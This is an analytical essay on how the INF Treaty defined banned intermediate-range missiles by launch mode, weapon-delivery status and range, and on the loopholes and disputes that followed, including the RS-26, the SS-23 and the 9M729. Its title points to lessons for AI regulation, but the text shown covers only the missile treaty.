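# How the INF Treaty defined the missiles it banned, the gaps and disputes that followed, and what this implies for defining banned AI systems

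## What the treaty banned and how its text is built

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and never to have such missiles again. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on December 8, 1987. It entered into force on June 1, 1988, and lapsed on August 2, 2019, when the United States withdrew. Despite its name, the treaty also covered missiles with conventional explosives. The parties could keep the nuclear warheads and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), reconfigure them for other weapons. Because the treaty banned a class of delivery vehicle, the two governments had to define in writing which missiles belonged to it.

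The treaty covered two kinds of missile, ballistic and cruise. A ballistic missile burns its rocket engines for the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target along an arc. A cruise missile is more like a small pilotless airplane, with wings and an engine that runs for most of the flight. Cruise missiles are slower than ballistic missiles, but they can fly low, which makes them hard to detect on radar.

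### From the SS-20 to the present

The dispute began with the SS-20, an accurate, road-mobile Soviet ballistic missile that carried three warheads. Moscow began deploying it in 1977, and NATO governments came to doubt that their existing forces could still deter an attack on Western Europe. In December 1979 they adopted what became known as the dual-track decision, under which the United States would seek talks while preparing to station two new missiles in Western Europe. These were the Pershing II ballistic missile and the BGM-109G, a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first of these missiles arrived in November 1983 and stayed away until January 1985. In July 1987 they accepted the "zero option", a 1981 American proposal under which neither side would keep any missiles of this kind. This account comes from the White House's *Intermediate-Range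 Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), the package that Reagan sent to the Senate with the treaty. The Soviet leadership had wanted the American missiles gone because they could reach Soviet territory very quickly. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, records that Moscow saw them as the most threatening weapons it faced.

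For a long time in the talks, the Soviet side wanted to limit only missiles in Europe, which would have made location part of the definition of a banned missile. The Americans refused because a road-mobile missile in Asia could be moved to Europe. The final text has no geographical condition, so it banned SS-20s in Siberia as well as those in Belarus.

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of June 1, 1991, as planned. The Soviet Union eliminated 889 from the upper part of the range band and 957 from the lower part, and the United States eliminated 677 from the upper part and 169 from the lower part. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and several other successor states took over its obligations under the treaty.

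The treaty ended over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which the United States said could fly farther than the treaty allowed. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave. He also cited China, which had never joined and was free to build as many such missiles as it liked, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Vladimir Putin responded to the withdrawal by promising that Russia would deploy no INF-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments dismissed the offer, saying Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

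That moratorium ended too, on August 4, 2025, when the Russian Foreign Ministry announced in a statement carried by the state news agency TASS that Russia would no longer observe it. Russia's stated reasons, listed in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025), included the US Army's Typhon, a ground-based Tomahawk launcher that American troops had taken to the Philippines and Australia for exercises. By then Russia was mass-producing a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, which it had already fired at Ukraine.

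No agreement had replaced the treaty by early December 2026. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that European diplomats are ready to discuss a narrower measure, limits on deploying certain types of missile, but quotes no draft or timetable.

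### How the articles fit together

The treaty has seventeen articles, a memorandum of data, and two protocols, one on elimination and one on inspection. The definition of a banned missile is spread across several articles, so a reader has to combine at least four of them to tell whether a particular weapon is legal. Some of the later disputes arose from how those articles fit together.

In the text that the Reagan Library (1987) publishes, Article II defines a ballistic missile as one with "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path", and a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift over most of its path. The article then narrows both terms. It defines a ground-launched ballistic missile (GLBM) as "a ground-launched ballistic missile that is a weapon-delivery vehicle", and a ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) in the same way. These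 definitions are partly circular. They add the condition about weapons, but none of the article's fifteen entries explains "ground-launched". The article also divides the range band in two, with "shorter-range" missiles from 500 to 1,000 kilometers and "intermediate-range" missiles above that. The division mattered mainly for the timetable, since the parties had to destroy the first group within eighteen months and the second within three years.

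Article III names the American Pershing II, BGM-109G and older Pershing IA, and the Soviet SS-20, SS-4, SS-5, SS-12 and SS-23. The treaty calls these "existing types", and Articles I, IV and V require the parties to destroy them. Because the missiles were listed by name, nobody had to prove how far they flew. Soviet officials put the SS-23's range at 400 kilometers, which would have left it outside the ban, but American negotiators insisted on including it. Once Article III named it, that figure no longer mattered, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s, to the anger of many of its officers.

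A list of names can only cover missiles that already exist, so Article VI forbids the parties to produce or flight-test any missile in the two range groups, or to produce its stages or launchers. The State Department's article-by-article analysis, part of the White House message, explains that the test ban reinforces the production ban, which is much harder to check. Satellites and other sensors would probably detect a flight test, and an army can have little confidence in a missile that it built in secret and never flew.

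Article VI does not mention research or design. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that in December 2017, with the treaty still in force, the Trump administration began work on concepts for a new ground-launched intermediate-range missile and described the work as compliant. It had a good case, because the text banned only production and flight-testing, and a government could make fair progress toward a banned missile before doing either.

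The same article let each side keep producing one type of stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, provided the two were not interchangeable. This exception covered the first stage of the SS-25, a legal Soviet intercontinental missile, which looked from the outside like the first stage of the banned SS-20. Because a satellite could not tell the two apart, the treaty also let American inspectors live at the gates of the Votkinsk plant, where Soviet workers had assembled both missiles.

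### The three tests

Under Articles II and VII, a missile is subject to the treaty if it is ground-launched, is a weapon-delivery vehicle, and has a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The State Department's analysis calls these three criteria "factors."

| Test | Where the text sets it | A missile that fails only this test |
|---|---|---|
| Launch from the ground | Article II(1) and (2); exception for test launches in Article VII(11) | A Tomahawk cruise missile on a warship |
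| Weapon-delivery vehicle | Article II(1) and (2); explained in Article VII(1) | A 1,000 km rocket of a type that no one has ever tested or deployed with a warhead |
| Range of 500 to 5,500 km | Article II(5) and (6); measuring rules in Article VII(4) | The SS-25 intercontinental missile |

The treaty banned a missile only if it met all three tests. A nuclear Tomahawk on a destroyer was legal because it was not launched from the ground, even though it had the range to hit the same cities as the truck-launched version.

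NATO governments worried about the SS-20 because it was accurate and mobile and carried three warheads, while Soviet leaders worried about the Pershing II because it would reach its targets so quickly. None of these qualities is among the treaty's three tests. Launch from the ground and range are proxies, measurable features that stand in for the danger a rule is aimed at. The negotiators had good reason to prefer them, since range can be measured, while two hostile governments could argue endlessly about whether a weapon is destabilizing. The drawback was that the treaty could ban missiles that weren't especially dangerous and allow others that were.

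### Type rules and exceptions

Article VII sets out how to apply the tests. Many of its provisions are what the State Department's analysis calls type rules, under which every object of a type counts as meeting a condition once one of them does. Under Article VII(1), if a party has flight-tested or deployed even one missile of a type to deliver a weapon, all missiles of that type count as weapon-delivery vehicles. The analysis adds that a dummy warhead is enough. Article VII(2) applies the same kind of rule to range, and Article VII(7) and (8) apply it to launchers.

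Without such a rule, an inspector who found two hundred missiles in a depot would have to show that each one was a weapon, and the owner could claim that these were for research. With it, one observed test is enough to classify all two hundred as weapons. A related device, the counting rule, fixes in advance how the parties count what they can see. Soviet missiles usually traveled inside canisters, so the treaty counted each canister of the kind used to launch an intermediate-range missile as a missile, unless the owner could satisfy the other side that it was empty. Both rules shifted the burden of proof from the inspecting party to the owner.

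A type rule can also cover launchers that have never fired a banned missile. The US Army has tested the Precision Strike Missile from HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, and in October 2021 the missile flew beyond its original design limit of 499 kilometers. In its August 2025 statement, the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that those tests would have made every HIMARS launcher illegal under the treaty. The treaty had ended by then, but the argument closely follows the wording of Article VII(8), under which, if one launcher has launched a banned missile, all launchers of its type count as launchers of that missile. How many launchers the rule covers therefore depends on what counts as the same type, and Article II does not define "type" either.

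The rest of Article VII consists largely of exceptions. Paragraph 3 exempts missiles that a party develops and tests solely to intercept objects above the earth's surface, such as air defense missiles. Paragraph 11 lets a party test a naval or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Paragraph 12 permits booster systems, which are rocket stages that carry another object up for a test, if the party meets conditions on their stages, purpose, number and launch sites. Each exception protected something both governments wanted to keep doing, but it also meant that a rocket launched from the ground could lawfully fly a thousand kilometers.

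### Loopholes, disputed readings and violations

Politicians tended to call everything they disliked about the other side's missiles a violation. They used the word for three different things, which need different remedies.

A loophole is something the text permits although it serves much the same purpose as what the text bans. For example, a country could build a new ground-launched ballistic missile, test it once to 5,600 kilometers, and then aim it at cities 2,000 kilometers away. The missile would be legal because it falls outside the treaty's range band, but the people in those cities would be no safer than before. Better inspection would not help, because the missile breaks no rule; only a new text would. American negotiators closed one such gap before the treaty was signed. They saw that the Soviet SS-12 and SS-23 could take over many of the SS-20's tasks, so they insisted on limits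 for shorter-range missiles as well.

In a disputed reading, the parties agree on what happened but disagree on what the treaty's words mean. For example, if a 1,500-kilometer cruise missile were carried on a ferry and fired only while the ferry was tied to the quay, one government might call this a launch from a ship and the other a launch from land. Article II does not define "ground-launched," so it could not settle the question. The treaty also provided no judge, only a Special Verification Commission where the parties themselves met to discuss compliance, and its sessions in 2016 and 2017 settled nothing.

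A violation is conduct that the text forbids on any fair reading. For example, if a country secretly builds fifty truck-mounted cruise missiles and has flown one of them 1,500 kilometers with a dummy warhead, the treaty clearly bans them, and the other side only needs evidence of what the country did.

The dispute over the American charge about the 9M729 was about facts. Russia never contested that a ground-launched cruise missile with a range over 500 kilometers would be illegal, but it said the 9M729's longest flight had covered less than 480. Russia's own complaints were mostly about what the treaty's definitions covered. The United States openly fired target rockets in missile defense tests, flew armed drones, and put a launcher of naval design on land in Romania, and the two countries disagreed about whether the treaty banned these systems.

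## Range: the 500 and 5,500 km limits and how range was measured

Range was the only one of the three tests that the negotiators expressed in numbers. The treaty banned missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, inclusive. These limits came mostly from geography and bargaining rather than engineering.

### Where the numbers came from

The upper limit is the oldest. In SALT II, an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons that they signed in 1979, the two governments had defined an intercontinental missile by a distance on the map. It was one that could fly farther than the shortest line between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union, which they put at 5,500 kilometers. Missiles above that line belonged in the separate talks on strategic arms. (Alaska spoiled the logic a little. In late 1986, when the plan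 was still to let each side keep 100 warheads, Soviet negotiators objected that shorter-range American missiles based there could hit Soviet territory.)

The 5,500 km limit did not determine whether a missile could hit Europe. A missile in western Russia can reach Paris whether its maximum range is 4,000 km or 10,000 km. Senators raised this in 1988, and the Congressional Research Service records the answers. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed that the Soviet Union could retarget its intercontinental missiles on Europe "with some disruption to their programming", and said that nothing in the treaty prevented it. Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the senators that long-range missiles, submarines and aircraft could serve the same purpose as the banned SS-20.

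Soviet negotiators introduced the 1,000 and 5,500 km figures to the INF talks in their opening proposal, which covered missiles and aircraft with ranges between the two, a class they called "medium-range." *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988) describes this proposal. It is a history that staff of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The 1,000 km line happened to fall in a gap between existing weapons, with the Soviet SS-12 below it and the American Pershing II above.

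The 500 km floor was the last limit to be set. In October 1986 the American delegation proposed limits on shorter-range missiles too, but it defined the band as running from the range of the SS-23 up to that of the SS-12, rather than in kilometers. Soviet officials supplied the number when George Shultz, the US secretary of state, visited Moscow in April 1987. They suggested a band of 500 to 1,000 kilometers, and the draft treaty they presented in Geneva on April 27 used 500 as its floor. NATO's foreign ministers adopted the same band in June.

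That draft also included the SS-23 among the missiles to go, although by Soviet reckoning it fell short of the new floor.

### Two ways to measure

The same rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead, and a cruise missile's range depends on its altitude and route. Anyone who writes a range limit therefore has to choose which distance counts.

Article VII(4) defined range one way for new ballistic missiles and another for new cruise missiles. Neither definition applied to the missiles that Article III listed by name. In the copy of the treaty posted by the Federation of American Scientists, a new ballistic missile's range is "the maximum range to which it has been tested." A new cruise missile's range is the greatest distance it can cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along its flight path as projected onto the earth's surface. On the natural reading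 of the projection rule, a cruise missile that flew in loops for 600 kilometers and crashed near its launcher would have a range of 600 kilometers.

The two rules differ because observers can judge a ballistic missile's range from a test more easily than a cruise missile's. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so outside observers can easily measure the distance it covers in a test. A cruise missile can turn, and its operators can bring it down long before it runs out of fuel, so observers learn very little from one flight about how far it could have gone. To estimate that, analysts also need to know its weight and fuel load, and they usually need data from several flights.

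The longest flight test set a ballistic missile's legal range, regardless of how far its engineers believed it could fly. For a cruise missile, a test was only evidence of the legal range, which might never be observed directly.

A small difference in fuel could decide whether the treaty banned a cruise missile. Suppose a missile burns 0.4 kilograms of fuel per kilometer. With 200 kilograms of fuel, it flies 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 kilometers and is banned, but with 10 kilograms less, it flies 475 kilometers and is legal.

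Now suppose a foreign intelligence agency knows the tank holds 190 kilograms but has to estimate the burn rate, and gets 0.38 kilograms per kilometer instead of 0.4. It would calculate a range of 190 ÷ 0.38 = 500 kilometers. The 5 percent error would lead the agency to classify a legal missile as banned, and it would have no easy way to find the mistake.

The phrase "standard design mode", which Article II does not define, left more room for argument. If the same missile burns 0.5 kilograms of fuel per kilometer when flying low, 200 kilograms will take it only 400 kilometers. Its owner could say that low flight was the standard mode because the missile would approach a defended target that way, while the other government could say that it would cruise higher for most of the way.

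So a designer could keep a cruise missile's official range down by making the fuel tank slightly too small, perhaps with room in the airframe for a larger one later, and by choosing a flight profile that burned more fuel as the official one. Short test flights did not lower the official range, though they did leave the other side with less evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia had tested its R-500 cruise missile to 360 kilometers, while some analysts thought its maximum range could be several times that. The 360-kilometer figure would have settled the status of a ballistic missile, but it did not settle the status of a cruise missile. Nor did the flight of under 480 kilometers that Russia cited in defense of another cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials did say that the R-500 was not the missile they were complaining about.

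### One long flight

The ballistic missile rule was easier to check but also easier to evade. A missile able to fly 700 kilometers counted as a 450-kilometer missile, below the 500-kilometer limit, if no one had flown it farther than 450 kilometers. Its owner could still test the engines hard by firing it on a steep trajectory that landed nearby.

A single flight beyond 5,500 kilometers was enough to put a missile above the banned range, as with the missile described earlier that flies once to 5,600 kilometers. Ten later test flights to 2,000 kilometers would not change that, even if they were closer to how the missile would be used in war. But the order of the tests matters. If the owner flew a 2,000-kilometer test first, the missile's maximum tested range on that day would be 2,000 kilometers, and the flight itself would break Article VI's ban on testing.

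During the 1988 ratification hearings, American senators asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile like the SS-20, fly it past 5,500 kilometers, and then test it at shorter ranges. Such a missile would not have needed much more range than the SS-20, which the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed at 5,000 kilometers (the Congressional Research Service gives 4,000). Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, told the senators that a missile tested even once beyond 5,500 kilometers would count as strategic and fall outside the treaty, however many shorter flights followed.

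The State Department then tried to narrow that answer. In a letter to the Foreign Relations Committee, it said that a missile could still count as a new type, covered by the ban, if its long flight used a different configuration of booster stages, warheads, and warhead-releasing section from the rest of its tests. On this view, a government could not strip a three-warhead missile down to one warhead, fly it 5,600 kilometers, put the other two back, and call the missile intercontinental. The department conceded that a missile flown to both distances in the same configuration was clearly not banned. It did not say whether the Soviet government agreed, which left the letter a weak fix, because an interpretation that one party sends to its own legislature does not bind the other party.

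A missile that escaped the ban because it had flown more than 5,500 kilometers counted against the limits on strategic weapons, in later years those of the New START treaty, which left its owner less room for other long-range missiles. That made the loophole less attractive and may help explain why more than twenty years passed before a real case came up.

### The RS-26 and the Oreshnik

That case was the RS-26, a Russian solid-fuel missile launched from a truck. The Congressional Research Service lists four flights from unclassified reports.

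| Date | Route | Distance | Reported payload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Plesetsk to Kura | about 5,800 km planned | one warhead | failed |
| May 2012 | Plesetsk to Kura | about 5,800 km | one warhead | succeeded |
| October 2012 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,050 km | one warhead | succeeded |
| June 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary-Shagan | 2,050 km | new payload, possibly several warheads | succeeded |

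This is almost exactly the sequence that worried the senators. Because the first missile failed, the RS-26's status as an intercontinental missile rested on a single flight, which exceeded the 5,500 km limit by about 300 km. All later flights were at intermediate range. Russia's other modern missiles of this family, the Topol-M and the Yars, fly much farther than 5,800 km, which suggests that the RS-26 had little range to spare.

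Russian officials called the missile intercontinental from the start, and its shorter flights to Sary-Shagan had an innocent explanation. Russia tests its missile defense radars there, so it had good reason to use the site to test a missile designed to get past defenses. It had also flown older SS-25s along the same route. Critics replied that Russia was preparing to deploy a missile meant for targets at intermediate range, regardless of how far it had flown in its longest test.

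The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation. The Obama administration left it out of its 2014 compliance report, and the 2018 report called it an "ICBM" (intercontinental ballistic missile) and said it was not the missile behind the American charge. That was correct under the treaty's text. The October 2012 flight was probably allowed under the State Department's 1988 letter, because the missile seems to have carried one warhead, as it had on the long flight in May. The June 2013 flight's compliance is doubtful if the new payload was a set of several warheads, but neither government has published the payload data needed to decide. Russia most likely used a loophole in the treaty rather than violating it with the RS-26.

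The Oreshnik, the intermediate-range missile that Russia has used against Ukraine, appears to be based on the RS-26, as the US Defense Department said after Russia first fired one, at the city of Dnipro in November 2024. Russia announced at the end of 2025 that it had stationed Oreshniks in Belarus.

If the treaty had still been in force, the Oreshnik's legality would have depended on whether it was a new type. If it was the same type as the RS-26, the RS-26's flight of May 2012 would have made it count as intercontinental too. If it was a new type, it would have needed its own test flight beyond 5,500 km. The treaty did not define "type", so each government could have chosen the answer that suited it. Russian officials describe the Oreshnik as a medium-range missile, a label they had avoided for the RS-26 but had no reason to avoid once the treaty had ended.

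### The SS-23 and the list of names

The SS-23, which the Soviet army called the Oka, is the opposite case, a missile that the range rule would have let go.

Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* reconstructs how that happened from Soviet papers and interviews. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, conceded the point in principle to Shultz on April 13, 1987, and Gorbachev confirmed it the next day. Shultz had warned that if the Soviet Union did not count the SS-23 as a missile with a range of more than 500 kilometers, the United States would have to put similar missiles in Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, would normally have attended such a meeting, but Gorbachev had him come in only after the concession, when the talk had moved on to strategic weapons. The defense minister, Sergey Sokolov,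 called the decision a "state crime."

The officers had a decent legal argument, since the treaty measured a new ballistic missile's range by its longest test, and the Oka's longest test was 400 kilometers. *INF Treaty*, a reference page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports the same complaint and notes that the list of named missiles was separate from the treaty's definition.

The officers were also less than candid in their argument. Savranskaya and Blanton found a Soviet file from October 16, 1987, prepared for a meeting of the senior officials who settled arms control questions. It put the Oka's "factual" capability at up to 600 kilometers, "with modification Oka-U". The wording leaves some doubt about whether the missiles already in service could fly that far or only an improved version could. The file recommended that the Soviet side not tell the Americans and keep to the figure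 of 400 kilometers. Akhromeyev himself was to present the item.

The same file shows how quickly a government's view of the right threshold can change. Since the Oka was lost, the file suggested lowering the floor to 400 kilometers so that the ban would also cover the Lance-2, a prospective American missile, but the floor stayed at 500.

Article III banned the Oka by name. Otherwise, the missile would have stayed legal because it had been tested to only 400 kilometers, even if every Oka in the field could fly 600. The Congressional Research Service notes that a listed missile stayed banned even if its owner altered it to fly a different distance. The treaty also named some undeployed missiles. Article X gave the parties six months to destroy the Soviet RK-55 cruise missile and the American Pershing IB, which had both been flight-tested but never entered service.

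The RS-26 shows the weakness of banning missiles by name. NTI describes it as "suspiciously similar in design" to the SS-20, which the treaty listed. The RS-26 did not exist in 1987, so the treaty could not list it too. Its resemblance to the SS-20 had no legal effect, and only the range rule could prohibit it.

Banning a missile by name can also cause political resentment that a range limit does not, because it singles out one weapon and the people who built it instead of applying to everyone's missiles. Soviet officers could see that the Oka (SS-23) was being scrapped even though its range on paper was below the limit. Akhromeyev later wrote that the affair opened the "first serious crack" between the Defense Ministry and Shevardnadze. The negotiators probably could not have avoided this. Without the list, the Soviet Union could have kept the Oka, and a list without the range rule would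 have let either side replace its banned missiles with new ones under different names.

### A stage that looked like another stage

Banning the SS-20 by name also banned its stages, so the treaty needed an exception for the first stage of the SS-25. Soviet negotiators disclosed that this stage resembled one of the SS-20's only in October 1987, weeks before the signing. Without the exception, a strict reading of the ban could have led to endless disputes over every SS-25 that left the factory.

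The exception in Article VI(2) allowed only one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. Because the SS-20 had more than one stage, a factory that made lookalikes of the first stage and nothing resembling the others could not be assembling complete SS-20s. According to the State Department's analysis in the package that the White House sent to the Senate, the United States had the same right for one stage of its Pershing.

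The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had come to think that a total ban made permanent monitoring of factories unnecessary, but the disclosure revived the idea, this time as a Soviet proposal. The thirty American inspectors at Votkinsk could take images through the wall of every missile canister that left the factory, and could open eight canisters a year to measure the stages inside. In *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), Glitman recalled three or four a year, but the agency's figure of eight dates from 1988 and is safer to use.

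Glitman had asked, half as a joke, about using an X-ray machine. A scientist told him that anything strong enough to see through a canister would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals." The negotiators wrote the machine into the treaty before it existed, and engineers then built one.

In the Senate, Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, argued that faulty drafting of the stage rule, including a double negative in one clause, left the Soviet Union free to make a key element of the SS-20. His complaint fits the end of Article VI(2), where a condition forbids a second stage that is similar to a banned one but *not* interchangeable with it. Read literally, the condition does not cover a second stage that *is* interchangeable, meaning one that would work in an SS-20. Paragraph 1 of the same article bans the production of such stages, which ought to be enough. But paragraph 2 begins "Notwithstanding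 paragraph 1", so a lawyer could have argued that it overrides that ban.

A member of the American delegation, writing in the Foreign Service Journal (2012), had little patience with the dispute. He says Senate Democrats needed a flaw so that they could take credit for fixing it in an election year, and that the administration had already rebutted the charge at length. The negotiators still went back to Geneva for a marathon session with Soviet counterparts, who were puzzled and very annoyed, and returned with a correction that won Nunn's vote. Whatever Nunn's motives were, the text allowed the literal reading, and this was much easier to fix in the spring of 1988 than it would have been after an inspector found an odd-looking stage at Votkinsk.

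## Payload: why conventional missiles were banned with nuclear ones

Neither the treaty's formal title nor the definitions in Article II, as reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, contain the word "nuclear". The definitions covered missiles that were weapon-delivery vehicles, and a conventional warhead counted as a weapon just as a nuclear one did.

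The treaty did not require nuclear warheads to be destroyed. In the autumn of 1987 Soviet negotiators argued that both sides should destroy them along with the missiles. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviets wanted to justify a demand about the American warheads on West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. The Americans objected, partly because they thought it would be very difficult to verify that a nuclear device had been destroyed. In October the two foreign ministers settled on a compromise in Moscow, under which each side would remove the nuclear device and the guidance parts from the front of a missile and then destroy the rest. A government could therefore keep the nuclear warhead, but it could not keep the missile even with the warhead removed.

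The treaty did set its interim limits in warheads. Twenty-nine months after it took effect, each side's deployed intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads. But Article VII(6) counted every missile as carrying the maximum number listed for its type, so nobody had to look inside. Each SS-20 counted as three warheads, so the limit allowed 60 of them, whatever they actually carried.

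### The trouble with a nuclear-only ban

Suppose the treaty had banned only nuclear missiles, and inspectors found 200 cruise missiles in a depot whose commander said they all carried high explosive. The inspectors could learn little from the outside of the missiles, because the same airframe can hold either kind of warhead. They could use a radiation detector or ask the commander to open a few missiles, and they might conclude that he was telling the truth.

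Their finding would hold only for that day. If a crew needed half a day to exchange one warhead, ten crews could arm all 200 missiles in ten days with nuclear warheads that the treaty had let the owner keep. To rule this out, the other side would have had to watch the missiles constantly or track the warheads, and neither government was likely to let foreigners that close to its nuclear weapons.

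Inspectors had much less to check under the actual rule. Article VII(10) counted the bare airframe of a banned cruise missile as a complete missile. For ballistic missiles stored in pieces, it counted the longest stage as a complete missile. According to the State Department's analysis, which the White House sent to the Senate, the negotiators chose these features because they were the easiest to observe by satellite and similar means.

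American officials faced a version of the harder problem at the same time in the separate talks on strategic arms, over nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. A White House paper of September 10, 1987, concluded that the best the United States could do was to offer unilateral statements about each side's nuclear missiles of this kind. The paper is in the Reagan Library's *The President* (2025), a digitized folder from the files of Frank Carlucci, then the national security adviser. The paper gives no reason for the conclusion, and the US Navy's wish to keep its missiles free of limits may have mattered as much as the difficulty of checking them. Still, when neither side can check the other's warheads, they can do little more than state their intentions.

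### The Pentagon's objection

The Soviet draft treaty of April 27, 1987, had already dropped any distinction between nuclear and conventional missiles. It applied to every ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

The Reagan administration settled its own position in September. The same White House paper lists the decisions behind a new American draft, which officials hoped to present the following Monday. One was to ban all armed ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges beyond 500 kilometers, including those with conventional warheads. The only reason it gives is that verification required this. The paper acknowledges that the United States and NATO would lose the option of building advanced conventional cruise missiles at these ranges. It adds that the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, "objects strongly" and that some conservatives might complain. That Monday,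 September 14, Reagan (1987) announced in *Statement on the Proposed Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* that his negotiator was presenting a draft that would eliminate all American and Soviet ground-based INF missiles.

The paper doesn't record Weinberger's reasons, but the military case is easy to reconstruct. An accurate cruise missile with a conventional warhead could hit a runway or a bridge far behind the front. Without it, NATO would have had to send pilots or use a nuclear weapon, and a president would have wanted another option in the first days of a war.

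The objectors could also point to one of the five American requirements for any INF agreement, which, according to the U.S. State Department, was that it must not harm NATO's conventional defenses. The United States had rejected Soviet proposals to limit aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs partly for this reason. It was awkward to protect those aircraft and then give up a conventional missile in a treaty about nuclear forces.

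However, NATO gave up only the option of deploying conventional cruise missiles, since the American ones stationed in Europe were nuclear. With an exemption for conventional missiles, the Soviet Union could also have built several hundred cruise missiles and declared them conventional, and American inspectors would have had to dispute the claim at the depot. According to Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said during the Senate's review that the chiefs had concluded the treaty was "militarily sufficient" and would not affect NATO's fundamental strategy.

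Weinberger was probably right that the missile would be useful, but exempting it would have required a way to tell a conventional cruise missile from a nuclear one and to be sure it stayed conventional. The paper mentions no proposal for doing either.

### One flight for the whole type

The treaty treated nuclear and conventional warheads alike, so the distinction that mattered was between missiles that delivered weapons and vehicles that did not. Under the type rule in Article VII(1), one test with a dummy warhead, which could be a block of concrete of the right weight and shape, was enough to classify a whole type as weapon-delivery missiles.

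For example, suppose a country builds 60 truck-launched cruise vehicles with a range of 1,200 kilometers and flies one of them with a dummy warhead. Under Article VII(1), all 60 count as weapon-delivery vehicles. Because they are launched from the ground, Article II(2) makes them ground-launched cruise missiles. The tested missile's range makes it intermediate-range, and Article VII(2) puts the other 59 in the same group. The country may not possess any of the 60 or build more. Removing the warheads from the other 59 would not exempt them, because no provision lets a type lose its weapon-delivery status.

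Article VII(2) also covered changes in range caused by changing warheads. Conventional warheads tend to be heavier than nuclear ones, which shortens a missile's range. Suppose a ballistic missile flies 700 kilometers with a 300-kilogram nuclear warhead but only 450 kilometers with a one-ton conventional warhead. The conventional version alone would fall below the 500-kilometer floor, but if both versions belong to one type, both are illegal. The owner would reply that they are two types, and the treaty had no definition of "type" to settle the dispute.

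Paragraph 2 refers to ground-launched missiles, but paragraph 1 begins with "a ballistic missile or a cruise missile" and does not specify where the missile is launched from. Read literally, paragraph 1 means that testing a missile with a warhead from a ship would make every missile of that type a weapon-delivery vehicle. An army could not then replace a naval cruise missile's warhead with cameras, launch it from a truck, and claim that it was not a weapon-delivery vehicle.

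### Cameras and decoys

A pilotless reconnaissance plane fit Article II's description of a cruise missile, but if no one had ever tested or deployed its type to deliver a weapon, it was not a "ground-launched cruise missile" under the treaty. An army could have kept 500 of them on trucks, each able to fly 1,500 kilometers and photograph airfields. It could also have kept long-range decoys, which draw fire away from real bombers by imitating them on enemy radar, because decoys don't deliver weapons themselves. Neither kind of vehicle appears in the State Department's account of this rule, so their status follows from the rule itself rather than from a special exemption.

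Negotiators had good reason to exempt such vehicles, since both armies used unarmed aircraft and rockets for research and training. (The rockets that the United States later used as targets in missile defense tests caused a separate dispute.) But the exemption recreated the problem of the depot on a smaller scale, because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether the bay of a reconnaissance vehicle holds a camera or explosives.

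A government preparing to break out of the treaty quickly could have built a large reconnaissance fleet and made warheads to fit it, without ever flying the two together. Deploying the armed version would have been a violation, but the other side might not have found out until the week a war began. Generals' distrust of untested weapons is the usual safeguard, but it was weaker here than for a new ballistic missile, because an airframe that has carried 200 kilograms of cameras for years will probably carry 200 kilograms of explosive just as well. Some reconnaissance drones were later armed, and Russia argued that the treaty banned them.

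### Senators ask what a weapon is

The treaty used the word "weapon" in its central definition without explaining it, and senators noticed this during the hearings of early 1988.

In an oral history published by ADST, Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the toughest questions of the hearings came from Senator Dan Quayle, an Indiana Republican. Quayle brought up systems that the treaty might affect. Glitman had no idea what they were, but they sounded to him like secret programs left out of the public budget. This led to a long argument, which other senators joined, about what a weapon is. When Quayle asked why the negotiators had not defined the word, Glitman replied that international law allowed them to rely on commonly understood words. Otherwise, he said, they would have had to attach a thesaurus and the Great Soviet Encyclopedia to the treaty.

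This was a fair answer for bombs and shells, but it was less convincing for devices that engineers had not yet built, such as a cruise missile that would fly past a radar and burn out its electronics with a pulse of microwaves. If such a device was not a weapon in the 1987 sense of the word, either side could have built a new generation of intermediate-range missiles around it. If it was a weapon, the United States was giving up future missiles that few people at the hearing had heard of.

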